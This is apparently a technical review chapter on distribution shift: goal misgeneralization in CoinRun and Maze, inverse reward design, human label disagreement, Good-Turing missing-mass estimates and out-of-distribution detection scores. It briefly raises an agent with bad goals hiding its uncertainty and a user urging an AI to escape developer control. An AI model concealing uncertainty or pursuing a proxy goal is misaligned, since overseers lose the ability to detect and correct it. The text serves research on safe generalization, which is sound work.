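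An easy choice between two candidates is of little use when both are poor. On the original CelebA data, where some training examples break the correlation, an older method called JTT reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group and DivDis only 55.0% when settings were tuned on validation examples with labels for the misleading feature. Without those labels, DivDis led JTT by 55.0% to 40.6%. Developers who already know which feature is misleading may therefore do better with a method that uses that knowledge.

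### Varying the training levels in CoinRun and Maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested how a little variety in training affects agents that learn by trial and error in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one in training. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward.

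In training, the coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. After training on 100,000 such levels, the agent played well. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin's position was random. They counted how often each agent missed the coin but still reached the end, and separately counted how often it died or got stuck, so that clumsy play would not be mistaken for a wrong goal. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

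An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, which makes raw scores misleading. *CoinRun*, the 2023 paper from Aligned AI, reports a separate test on 50,000 levels with random coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed program that keeps moving and jumping to the right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained only with coins at the right end | 59.13% |
| ACE agent that pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
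| ACE agent after a person chose between the goals | 71.70% |

The trained agent was less than four points better than the fixed program, and avoiding monsters and holes may account for that. The ACE agents had recorded the first 50 steps of play in 50 of the new levels, without any information about reward. From these recordings, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person then saw one high-scoring image for each and chose the coin. With that single answer, ACE scored about six points higher than when pursuing both goals. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the figures do not separate misses caused by a wrong goal from those caused by poor play.

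Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure with a different learning algorithm. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's score barely changed, which confirmed that it had been collecting coins by accident. They then drew every coin's position from a stretch at the right end of the level, rather than placing a few coins anywhere, and widened that stretch step by step. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in new levels. The training data only had to cover enough positions to make the coin a better predictor of reward than the end of the level.

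Correcting the agent's behavior took more varied training in Maze, a game in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in stages. As the region grew, the agent performed better on mazes with cheese anywhere, but it still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

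It is not clear why a narrow range was enough in one game and not in the other. Perhaps the mouse loses little by heading for the corner when the cheese is always nearby, whereas an agent that jumps over a coin may never return to it. The two research groups also used different learning algorithms. Developers cannot assume that 2% or 20% will work for their own task, so they need to test the trained agent on cases that vary freely.

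Longer training games can add variety without new levels. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a grid with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on games of that length learned to value shields too highly. In longer games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had also practiced without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

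Random variation can also help against wrong goals that developers haven't identified, unlike examples aimed at one suspected goal. In CoinRun, a developer might guess that the agent had learned to go to the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, so the system contained two different wrong goals. Putting the coin in the middle of the level distinguishes both from the goal of reaching the coin.

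Variation cannot resolve ambiguity about what the designers want. In another version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape rather than the colour.

Shah and colleagues add that developers have to anticipate which features to vary, and they illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical assistant that arranges a user's social life. If its training ended before the COVID-19 pandemic, it may have learned to book restaurants when the real goal was to arrange meetings wherever the user preferred. Diaries from before the pandemic would not distinguish these goals, so someone would have had to think of asking what to do if eating out became dangerous.

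### Asking about cases that have not happened

From 2017, researchers developed methods for choosing which questions of this kind to ask. They started with the reward function, a formula that scores an agent's behaviour by weighting each feature that matters. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the formula as evidence of what its designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer rewards short routes, penalises grass and forgets that there might be lava.

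They assume that designers tend to write formulas that work well in the training environment:

P(w | w*) ∝ exp( β V(w, w*) )

Here w is the set of weights that the designer wrote, and w* is the set that would express what the designer wanted. V(w, w*) is the average true reward, measured by w*, that an agent following w would earn in the training environment, and β is the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w* after the robot receives w. Because the training map contains no lava, V is the same whatever weight w* gives to lava. Therefore w provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as it was before receiving w.

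To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples several sets of weights that fit and plans for the worst of them. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava, a detour loses 4 points, and the sampled weights for lava are 5, 0 and −10. The direct route could lose 10 points, so the robot takes the detour. In simple simulated maps, the method reliably avoided lava. It worked less well when the designer's formula scored a terrain classifier's output instead of the raw sensor readings. The robot then had to find weights on the raw readings that would reproduce the designed behaviour, and also work out how uncertain to be about them. The method also makes the robot too cautious, because a robot that avoids everything its designer failed to mention will avoid an unexpected pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to progress.

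In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer still writes formulas, but writes one for each environment, and the method combines them as separate pieces of evidence. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, instead ask the designer a series of questions. In their example, Alice adjusts the weights of a flight-booking agent until it chooses the right flight from a training list. She never penalises overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picks one. The method then has her choose between two formulas, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice of the daytime flight shows that she would pay more to avoid flying at night.

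The method selects the question with the highest expected information:

information = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w*) ]

H is the answer's entropy, or unpredictability, and E is the average over the sets of weights that remain possible. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to Alice minding overnight flights and not minding them. A question she would answer one way if she minds them and the other way if she doesn't is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If she would choose at random in either case, her answer is just as unpredictable, but the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Subtracting the second term therefore keeps the system from favoring questions that would only reveal a person's indecision.

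In simulations, asking users to choose from small sets of options gave better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions, even when the sets were random. Choosing questions by how informative they were improved the results substantially. The simulated users answered according to the same model of human choice that the method assumes, and real people would probably follow that model less closely.

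ReQueST, the method of Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, invents the situations as well as the questions. It first learns to simulate the environment from recorded behaviour. It then searches for simulated sequences of events that are likely to be informative, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The search looks for four kinds of sequence:

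- those on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- those with a very high predicted reward, which may expose behaviour that the model overrates
- those with a very low predicted reward, which provide examples of danger
- those unlike anything that people have labelled so far

A penalty for improbable events keeps the sequences realistic enough for people to judge.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the purpose of ReQueST with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless the driver diverts it towards one. In ordinary training cases, one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. A driver who minimises deaths and one who refuses to cause harm by diverting the train would act alike in these cases. ReQueST would generate the rare case where the two principles conflict because the other track has people on it, but fewer than the current track.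 In a simple navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and used a three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples near a cliff edge. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than ordinary trial and error, and most of the rest were contractors' mistakes while recording. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world so that ReQueST could learn to simulate it, while one contractor spent 10 hours judging the simulated clips. Most of the human effort therefore went into making realistic hypothetical cases rather than answering questions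 about them. A simulator built this way also depends on its recordings, so it would be unlikely to show lava if no recording contained any.

### When advance work repays its cost

Whether to settle an ambiguity before release depends partly on how often it will arise. Consider a service that handles a million inputs a day and pays $2 each time it has to ask a person a question. An ambiguity that affects 1 input in 10,000 leads to 100 questions a day, which cost $200. If a $5,000 data collection removes the ambiguity, it repays itself in 25 days. In general,

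days to repay = C / (N × p × q)

where C is the cost of the collection, N the number of inputs a day, p the share of them that are ambiguous and q the price of a question.

| How often the ambiguity arises | Cost of questions | Time for $5,000 to repay itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 inputs | $200 a day | 25 days |
| 1 in 1 million | $2 a day | Nearly 7 years |
| 1 in 100 million | About $7 a year | Nearly 700 years |

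For a service that will run for one year, the break-even point is about 1 input in 146,000. The assumption that the collection removes all the ambiguity is optimistic. If it removes 80%, the first case takes 31 days to break even.

Preventing serious damage can also justify the expense, even when the case is rare. Suppose the system misses the ambiguity in the last row one time in ten, and each miss does $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $100 a day, so the same $5,000 pays for itself in 50 days. The cost of asking a question hardly affects this result.

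The calculation also leaves out the answers' value as data. In the first row, one day of operation produces 100 labels for disputed inputs at a cost of $200. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this could be more than enough to choose between two good heads. When mistakes do little harm and the system reliably detects the ambiguity, developers may save money by releasing it and learning from the answers to the first day's questions. Resolving the ambiguity before deployment is easier to justify when the system would act on the wrong concept without asking anyone.

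### When people disagree about the answer

Some inputs remain ambiguous after any number of labels because people honestly disagree about them. Developers usually ask several people and keep the majority answer. Suppose that 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 60 say that it does while 40 say that the first sentence leaves the matter open. Training on the majority label minimises −log q, where q is the model's probability for "follows", so it pushes q towards 100%. Training on the spread of answers minimises

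−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. The model then learns to reproduce the disagreement.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on judgements of sentence pairs, politeness and hard-to-classify pictures. Training on the spread was significantly more accurate for sentence pairs (55.3% against 51.8%) and about equally accurate on the other two tasks. It also brought the models' probabilities closer to the human ones. The paper says this distance fell by 32% on average, but its detailed results work out at 32% for pictures, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs.

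The models' uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely, but the correlation was still weak. For sentence pairs, it rose from 0.13 to 0.28. A system that used this uncertainty to decide when to consult a person would still miss many contested cases.

In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a language model. They had it give a probability for each possible label and rewarded it for matching the spread of human labels, with extra weight for disputed examples. On sentence pairs from the same source, the distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.375 before training. Training on majority labels increased the distance to 0.477 while raising accuracy from 60% to 70%. Training on the spread reduced the distance to 0.181 and raised accuracy to 77%. The gain was much smaller for emotions in recorded speech, where the distance was 0.544 after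 training on the spread and 0.580 after training on majority labels.

This approach costs more because each example needs several labellers, though Singh and colleagues found that it helped with judging politeness even with fewer than seven labellers per example. The spread of labels also depends on who the labellers are. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people's demographic background affects how they judge politeness, so a model may reproduce the disagreements of a group that differs from its users.

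A 60–40 split among labelers does not settle what the system should do. The split may reflect a blurred picture, a vague rule or a real difference in values, and each needs a different remedy. Developers can test for a vague rule by rewriting it and having a new group label the same inputs. If the answers converge, the wording was probably the problem. If they remain split and the inputs are clear, the developers need a policy for contested cases, such as following the majority, reporting both views or leaving the choice to the user.

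## How much of deployment stays uncovered, and why

Labels, new examples and clearer rules settle only the cases that someone finds or imagines before release. Developers cannot list the remaining cases, but they can estimate how often such cases will occur. The estimate requires a log of ordinary inputs sorted by kind, such as diagnosis, traffic situation or type of request.

### Estimating what a sample missed

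The missing mass is the total probability, in deployment, of all kinds of input absent from the sample. Simple counting cannot measure it, because a kind with no examples makes up 0% of the sample. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) points out that the observed shares therefore always put the missing mass at zero.

The usual alternative is the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing devised it while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details.

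One way to justify it is to imagine that a log holds n inputs and one more arrives. The newcomer is of an unseen kind exactly when its kind appears only once among all n + 1 inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, their order carries no information, so the last input is no more likely than any other to be the only one of its kind. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of inputs:

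E[M(n)] = E[K₁(n + 1)] / (n + 1)

Here M(n) is the missing mass after n inputs, K₁(n + 1) is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among n + 1 inputs, and E denotes an average over possible samples. Decrouez, Grabchak and Paris (2016), in *Finite sample properties of the mean occupancy counts and probabilities*, give this identity, which is exact. Developers do not have the extra input, so they use the log they have:

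missing mass ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / n

If 400 kinds of input appear exactly once in a log of 100,000 inputs, the estimated share of new inputs whose kind is not in the log is 400 / 100,000, or 0.4%. A service that receives a million inputs a day should then expect about 4,000 of them to be of kinds not in the log.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee on the error of this estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

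1/n + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ) / n )

For 100,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1.6 percentage points, so the developers can be sure only that the missing mass is below about 2%. The typical error is much smaller, because a count of 400 rare kinds usually varies by about 20 between samples, which changes the estimate by 0.02 percentage points.

The guarantee limits the absolute error, so when the missing mass is tiny, the estimate can still be off by a large factor. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a new proof that no method achieves a small relative error for every possible distribution, even with unlimited data. The Good-Turing estimate does achieve it when the probabilities of successive kinds fall as a power of their rank, a common pattern in real data. It can fail when the probabilities drop much faster, for instance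 when each kind is half as likely as the one before.

A more practical problem is that a single record can change the estimate considerably when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes 15 answers from a language model to a question about which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%. With one more or one fewer such meaning, it would have been 27% or 13%. The paper's correction moves the estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when kinds seen once make up more of the sample. Here it gave 20.4%, compared with a true value of 21% in the paper's model of the example. With so few records, collecting more is likely to help more than any correction.

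The log can also be used to estimate how much more data would help. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, a 2025 paper on uncertainty in generative models, estimates that each further input lowers the missing mass by about 2K₂/n², where K₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the log of 100,000 inputs contains 100 such kinds, another 10,000 inputs would lower the missing mass from 0.4% to about 0.38%.

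### How slowly the missing mass falls

The improvement is small because the remaining kinds are rare. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, starts from a formula for the average missing mass. If kind k has probability p(k), a sample of n inputs lacks it with probability (1 − p(k))ⁿ, and it arrives next with probability p(k). Adding up all the kinds gives

E[M(n)] = Σ p(k) (1 − p(k))ⁿ

Take the case in which the kth most common kind has probability c/k², where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sample will almost certainly contain the kinds that are much more common than 1 in n, and it will lack most of those that are much rarer. The boundary lies where c/k² = 1/n, which is at k = √(cn). The missing mass is roughly the total probability of the kinds beyond that point:

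Σ c/k² over k > √(cn) ≈ c / √(cn) = √(c/n)

The missing mass therefore falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. The service with 4,000 unfamiliar inputs a day would need a log of 10 million inputs to reduce them to 400, and one of a billion to reduce them to 40.

Other distributions give very different results:

| Probabilities of the kinds | Missing mass after n inputs | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
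|---|---|---|
| m kinds, all equally likely | About e^(−n/m) | 2.3m more inputs |
| Each kind a fixed fraction as likely as the one before | Proportional to 1/n | 10 times as much |
| Proportional to 1/k² | Proportional to 1/√n | 100 times as much |
| Proportional to 1/k^1.1 | Proportional to 1/n^(1/11) | 100 billion times as much |

Hutter's model learner memorises the answer for each kind and fails on every new one. Real networks can generalise, but their error may still decline slowly. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies networks trained on artificial data in which simple features combine into more complex ones. When the frequencies of the simple features followed a power law, classification error eventually fell at the rate Hutter's formula predicts. For predicting the next symbol in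 a sequence, however, the power law had no effect on the long-run rate. The formula is therefore a reasonable warning about rare cases, but it does not predict the error of every network.

### Blind-spot mass and the choice of kinds

One example of a kind is often too few to learn from. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count every kind with fewer than τ examples:

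B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over all kinds x with fewer than τ examples

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary missing mass. At τ = 5, Pal and colleagues report that it is about 95% for two unrelated datasets: 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, and 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They conclude that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

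The hospital figure mostly reflects the size of the sample. It implies that only 14 of the 275 admissions had a code with five or more examples, so at most two codes reached the threshold. To be expected five times in 275 admissions, a diagnosis would have to account for about 1.8% of them, and few diagnoses are that common in a hospital that treats many conditions. With 27,500 admissions, a share of 0.018% would be enough.

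Pal and colleagues describe the measure as a Good-Turing estimate, but they took the probabilities directly from the shares in the sample, which gives unseen kinds no weight. A Good-Turing calculation at the same threshold would give the same figure or a slightly higher one, because it would add only the inputs whose kind appeared exactly five times.

The division into kinds matters more for the sensor data. Five activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, had more than 120 recordings each and made up half the dataset. If each activity counts as one kind, B(5) cannot exceed about 50%. Pal and colleagues reached 95% by dividing the activities finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. In a public dataset, they increased the number of kinds from 14 to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. Since they could have chosen coarser or finer divisions,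 the agreement between the two 95% figures is weak evidence of a general law.

Research on driving shows the same dependence. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a dataset of 113,767 short driving segments that covered 97% of the possible classes under one coarse scheme. Under the full scheme, the same segments covered 26% and left 3,702 classes without an example. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a database can reach full coverage if its only categories are driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere. These percentages count classes, so a very rare situation counts as much as a common one.

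A sensible way to divide inputs into kinds is to group two together if learning the right answer to one would enable the system to answer the other. Cows on grass and cows on sand are then different kinds for a network that relies on scenery, but the same kind for one that recognises the animal. Developers can test a proposed division by leaving one kind out of training and measuring accuracy on it. If accuracy stays high, the division is finer than it needs to be.

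High accuracy on rare kinds is quite possible. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy A into its accuracy on well-covered kinds and on the rest:

A = (1 − B) × A(covered) + B × A(rare)

If the blind-spot mass B is 95% and the model is right 90% of the time overall, its accuracy on the rare kinds of input must be at least 89.5%, even if it never errs on the others. A large blind-spot mass therefore means that the system relies heavily on generalisation, without showing that the generalisation is wrong.

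### Why unfamiliar cases are expected to continue

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut argues that distribution shift is inevitable for agents deployed in the real world. Plaut considers several ways to avoid the problem. Developers could try to cover every situation in training, or to train a system that always generalises correctly. They could also supervise the system constantly, but people cannot watch every action of a growing number of systems, and may respond too slowly to stop a mistake. An AI supervisor could also fail in an unfamiliar situation.

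Plaut proposes that the agent should recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives. The work so far includes a theorem about learning from a mentor and experiments with video games and language models. Plaut attributes some failures to causes other than distribution shift. Some faults are present in training but too rare to notice, and several agents can cause harm together even if each behaves safely alone.

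An agent with bad goals might also hide its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this and intends the approach to be part of training, where developers would make the agent uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask. The approach therefore still depends on training to produce an agent that asks.

The argument for inevitability has separate premises that need different evidence:

- **The long tail:** there are too many rare situations to sample them all.
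- **The changing world:** situations arise that did not exist during training.
- **The undetermined action:** in some new situations, nothing the system has learned settles what it should do.

Either the long tail or the changing world is enough to show that unfamiliar inputs will arise. A system may still handle them correctly. If it fails on an input for which its training determined the correct answer, a better training method could correct the failure without new information. If its training left the correct action undetermined, the system needs outside information, or at least a default that is safe under every plausible answer.

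### The long tail

Many researchers treat this premise as obvious. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on driving data, says it is usually impractical to expose a system to every possible event. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, assumes that developers will never train a language model on all the contexts it will meet. Missing-mass estimates are better evidence because they quantify the probability of inputs not yet seen. They support only this premise, since they assume a fixed distribution and do not measure whether the right answers are known.

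One reply, made in the January 2026 essay *Broadening the training set for alignment*, is that broad training can teach the right generalisation without covering every case. The essay compares the training data to an island, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake on the island, with familiar examples on either side. If it has seen forks with three to five tines, a fork with six is in a bay, because it is familiar in most respects but outside the range in one that matters. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out to sea.

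More varied training examples can fill gaps within the range of inputs a system handles and extend that range. Developers can vary details that should not matter, such as lighting, and add borderline cases after deciding how the system should classify them. The essay recommends the same approach for high-stakes decisions, such as whether an AI system should help a user who argues persuasively that it ought to escape its developer's control. Most training would still concern ordinary uses, so the added coverage would be thin. The essay also warns that this added training could fail if it conflicts with the rest, and reports little direct testing of the idea.

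The CoinRun experiments give this reply some support, since a limited range of coin positions was enough. How well the reply holds depends on whether a rule connects the new case to the old ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them. A system that has learned to add can get a new sum right, but knowing a million people's birthdays does not reveal the next person's. Kalai and Vempala show that a well-calibrated language model should produce false statements at a rate at least roughly equal to the missing mass of such arbitrary facts. Broad training therefore shortens the tail of systematic cases much more than the tail of arbitrary ones.

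Another reply is that developers can cover a narrow setting. Plaut restricts the claim about coverage to sufficiently general environments, and the mathematics supports that restriction. If there are only m kinds of input and the sample size n is larger than m, the average missing mass is at most m/(e × n), where e is about 2.718. Decrouez and colleagues give this bound, which holds however the probabilities are spread across the kinds. With 1,000 kinds and a million logged inputs, the average missing mass is less than 0.04%.

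Developers can also calculate how many inputs they must collect to see every kind that occurs above a chosen frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) does this for motorway driving using the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. If there are 1,000 kinds and each makes up at least 1 in 10,000 inputs, about 99,000 inputs will include all of them with 95% confidence, though rarer kinds may still be missing.

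These calculations apply only while the setting stays closed. A factory can fix the lighting and camera and admit only approved parts, but a motorway operator cannot keep out every animal or fallen load. Even the factory needs a way to detect unapproved parts, so closing off a setting usually requires some simple run-time handling. That check may be much easier than recognising every unfamiliar input to a general-purpose system.

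General-purpose models weaken the long-tail premise in a different way. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) describes foundation models as networks trained on massive, varied data, then adapted to many tasks. A cow on a beach is unlikely to be new to such a model. However, an input can resemble data from one stage of training but not another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding request in an unusual format. Similar text may have appeared in the initial training but not in the later training on following instructions, so the model may have learned the answer but misread the request.

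Wang and colleagues also argue that the deployment of foundation models is open-ended because developers cannot list or limit the possible shifts when they design the system. They conclude that no method whose coverage is fixed at design time can cover such a deployment. This follows almost by definition if covering an input means having it on a list, but not if it means answering correctly, since a general rule can be right about cases that nobody listed, as the rule for addition is. Their claim is more convincing for combinations of shifts. For example, a doctor may ask about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients, and a model that could handle either alone may fail when they occur together.

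People also use general-purpose models for a much wider range of tasks than they would use a cow classifier for, so broader training does not necessarily mean a smaller missing mass. Developers would have to measure it on the requests users send.

### A changing world

Good-Turing estimates do not account for situations that do not exist yet. A restaurant-booking assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic could have had a missing mass close to zero and still have met an unfamiliar problem soon afterwards. The evidence that new situations keep arising is historical, and it includes changes that the system itself causes. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) calls these changes auto-induced distribution shift. For example, a news feed that shows more sport may increase its readers' interest in sport, and so change the behaviour it has to predict. The effect can also be hostile, as in MIRI's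 example of an army that disguises its tanks after learning about the classifier.

Frequent retraining shortens the gap between a change and the system's response. As an illustration, suppose that new kinds appear every day and that each day's new kinds add 100 inputs to the daily traffic from then on. If the developers retrain every T days and need L days to collect and label examples before each update, the average number of uncovered inputs a day is

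100 × (L + T/2)

| Time between updates | Uncovered inputs a day, no delay | Uncovered inputs a day, three-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 7 days | 350 | 650 |
| 1 day | 50 | 350 |

More frequent updates help a lot at first, but the delay soon becomes the main limit. The gap never closes, because a new kind of input usually has to appear before anyone can collect examples of it. The table also assumes that every update works, but retraining can introduce new errors.

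Wang and colleagues argue that changing a model's parameters can achieve only so much, because some answers require information that is neither stored in the model nor present in the input, such as facts that postdate training or the contents of private documents. A model that can search a collection of documents updated every day can answer questions about yesterday's news without retraining or human intervention. They argue that exact multi-digit arithmetic is also beyond what parameter changes can achieve, but they rely largely on 2023 experiments for this, and giving the model a calculator solves the problem anyway. They accept that larger models will continue to improve in many unfamiliar situations, but their point about missing information applies to models of any size.

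### When the right action is undetermined

In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. After deployment, it finds a vase there. The robot cannot determine from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The original CoinRun levels left the agent's goal undetermined in the same way, and Young's proof supports a stricter form of the premise.

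Developers could add vases to the training data, as Plaut acknowledges, just as varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun. But being able to add any one object does not mean they could build an affordable dataset that includes every object in advance, and if the changing-world premise is true, some of those objects do not exist yet.

The vase example is less convincing for a robot controlled by a general-purpose model. Such a model has probably been trained on enough text about vases to infer that owners rarely want them broken. That training is less likely to show whether a given owner wants to keep a chipped vase that stands in front of the coffee machine. General knowledge removes many of the uncertainties Plaut describes, but not those that depend on a particular person's wishes or on private facts.

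An undetermined answer also doesn't always require a person. The robot can walk around the vase without knowing its value, much as the robot in the lava example took a detour. It only needs to recognise that breaking the vase might be bad and that avoiding it has little downside. It has a reason to ask when every available action, including waiting, might be a serious mistake under some plausible answer, or when the downside of caution would be too great.

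### When there are enough cases to matter

A large service will almost certainly receive some unfamiliar inputs. With a missing mass of one in a million, a service that handles a million inputs a day would receive one new kind of input a day on average. A household robot that meets 100 situations a day would encounter a new kind about once every 27 years. The owner of one robot could reasonably ignore that risk, but a manufacturer with 10,000 of them would face about one new case a day.

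How much these cases matter also depends on how often the system gets them wrong and how much harm the mistakes do. If the service with 4,000 unfamiliar inputs a day gets 10% of them wrong but only 1% of the familiar ones, it makes 400 mistakes a day on unfamiliar inputs and 9,960 on familiar ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the unfamiliar inputs cause only about 4% of the harm, and the developers should probably improve accuracy on familiar inputs first. If a mistake on an unfamiliar input is 50 times as harmful, the unfamiliar inputs cause about two thirds of the harm.

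Pal and colleagues account for such consequences by weighting each situation by its risk. In their illustration, walking downstairs and falling forwards both have fewer than the required 150 examples. Walking downstairs makes up 8.6% of the recordings and falling forwards 7.3%, so walking downstairs contributes more to the unweighted total. With a weight of 1 for falls and 0.6 for walking downstairs, falls contribute more, and collecting examples of them becomes the higher priority. The weights are a matter of judgement, and people cannot assign them to dangers they have not foreseen.

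A long tail can also make run-time handling cheaper than advance coverage, even when advance coverage is possible. If unseen kinds make up 0.4% of inputs (the missing mass) and none exceeds one in a million, there must be at least 4,000 of them. Collecting data on each for $5,000 would cost at least $20 million. Asking a person about all 4,000 unfamiliar inputs that arrive each day, at $2 each, would cost $8,000 a day, so the data collection would take nearly seven years to pay for itself. A single collection may cover many related kinds, which would shorten that time considerably. A fallback can also cover many kinds at once, without developers having to name them, but it can help only with inputs that the system recognises as unfamiliar.

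## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

A detector calculates a score for each input and flags the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The input has no label, so the detector has to calculate the score from the input itself or from the numbers the network computes while processing it.

### Four common scores

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If f_k is the logit for label k, the score is

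max over k of exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c)

where the sum runs over all labels c. The detector flags inputs with a low score, which assumes that networks are less confident about unfamiliar inputs. The pictures of clothing that Mukhoti and colleagues gave to digit classifiers show how this can fail.

The energy score uses the logits without converting them into probabilities:

log Σ exp(f_c)

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives a photograph of a cat logits of 8 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and gives a photograph of an airplane logits of 2 and −4. The gap is 6 in both cases, so the highest probability is 99.75% for both. The energy scores are about 8 and 2, so a threshold of 5 separates them. The threshold works only if familiar inputs produce larger logits. An airplane with a strongly cat-like feature could have both a high probability and a high energy score.

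Other detectors ignore the output and measure distance in feature space. The features z(x) are the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for input x. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the kth closest training example:

‖ z(x) − z(kth nearest training example) ‖

The Mahalanobis distance instead compares the input with the average features μ_c of each class, and allows for how much each feature normally varies:

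min over c of (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Here S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first and only 0.25 for the second. Both distances work only if the features preserve whatever makes the input unusual. For example, training a network to separate cats from dogs does not encourage it to learn features that represent wings.

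The last score is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of M separately trained copies. If p_m is the set of probabilities from copy m and p̄ is their average,

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

where H is entropy. The formula has the same form as the one for choosing which question to ask a designer. The disagreement is 0 bits if every copy gives 50% each to "4" and "9", as for a digit halfway between them, and 1 bit if half the copies are certain of a 4 and half are certain of a 9. The score can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which the training data left the copies free to differ.

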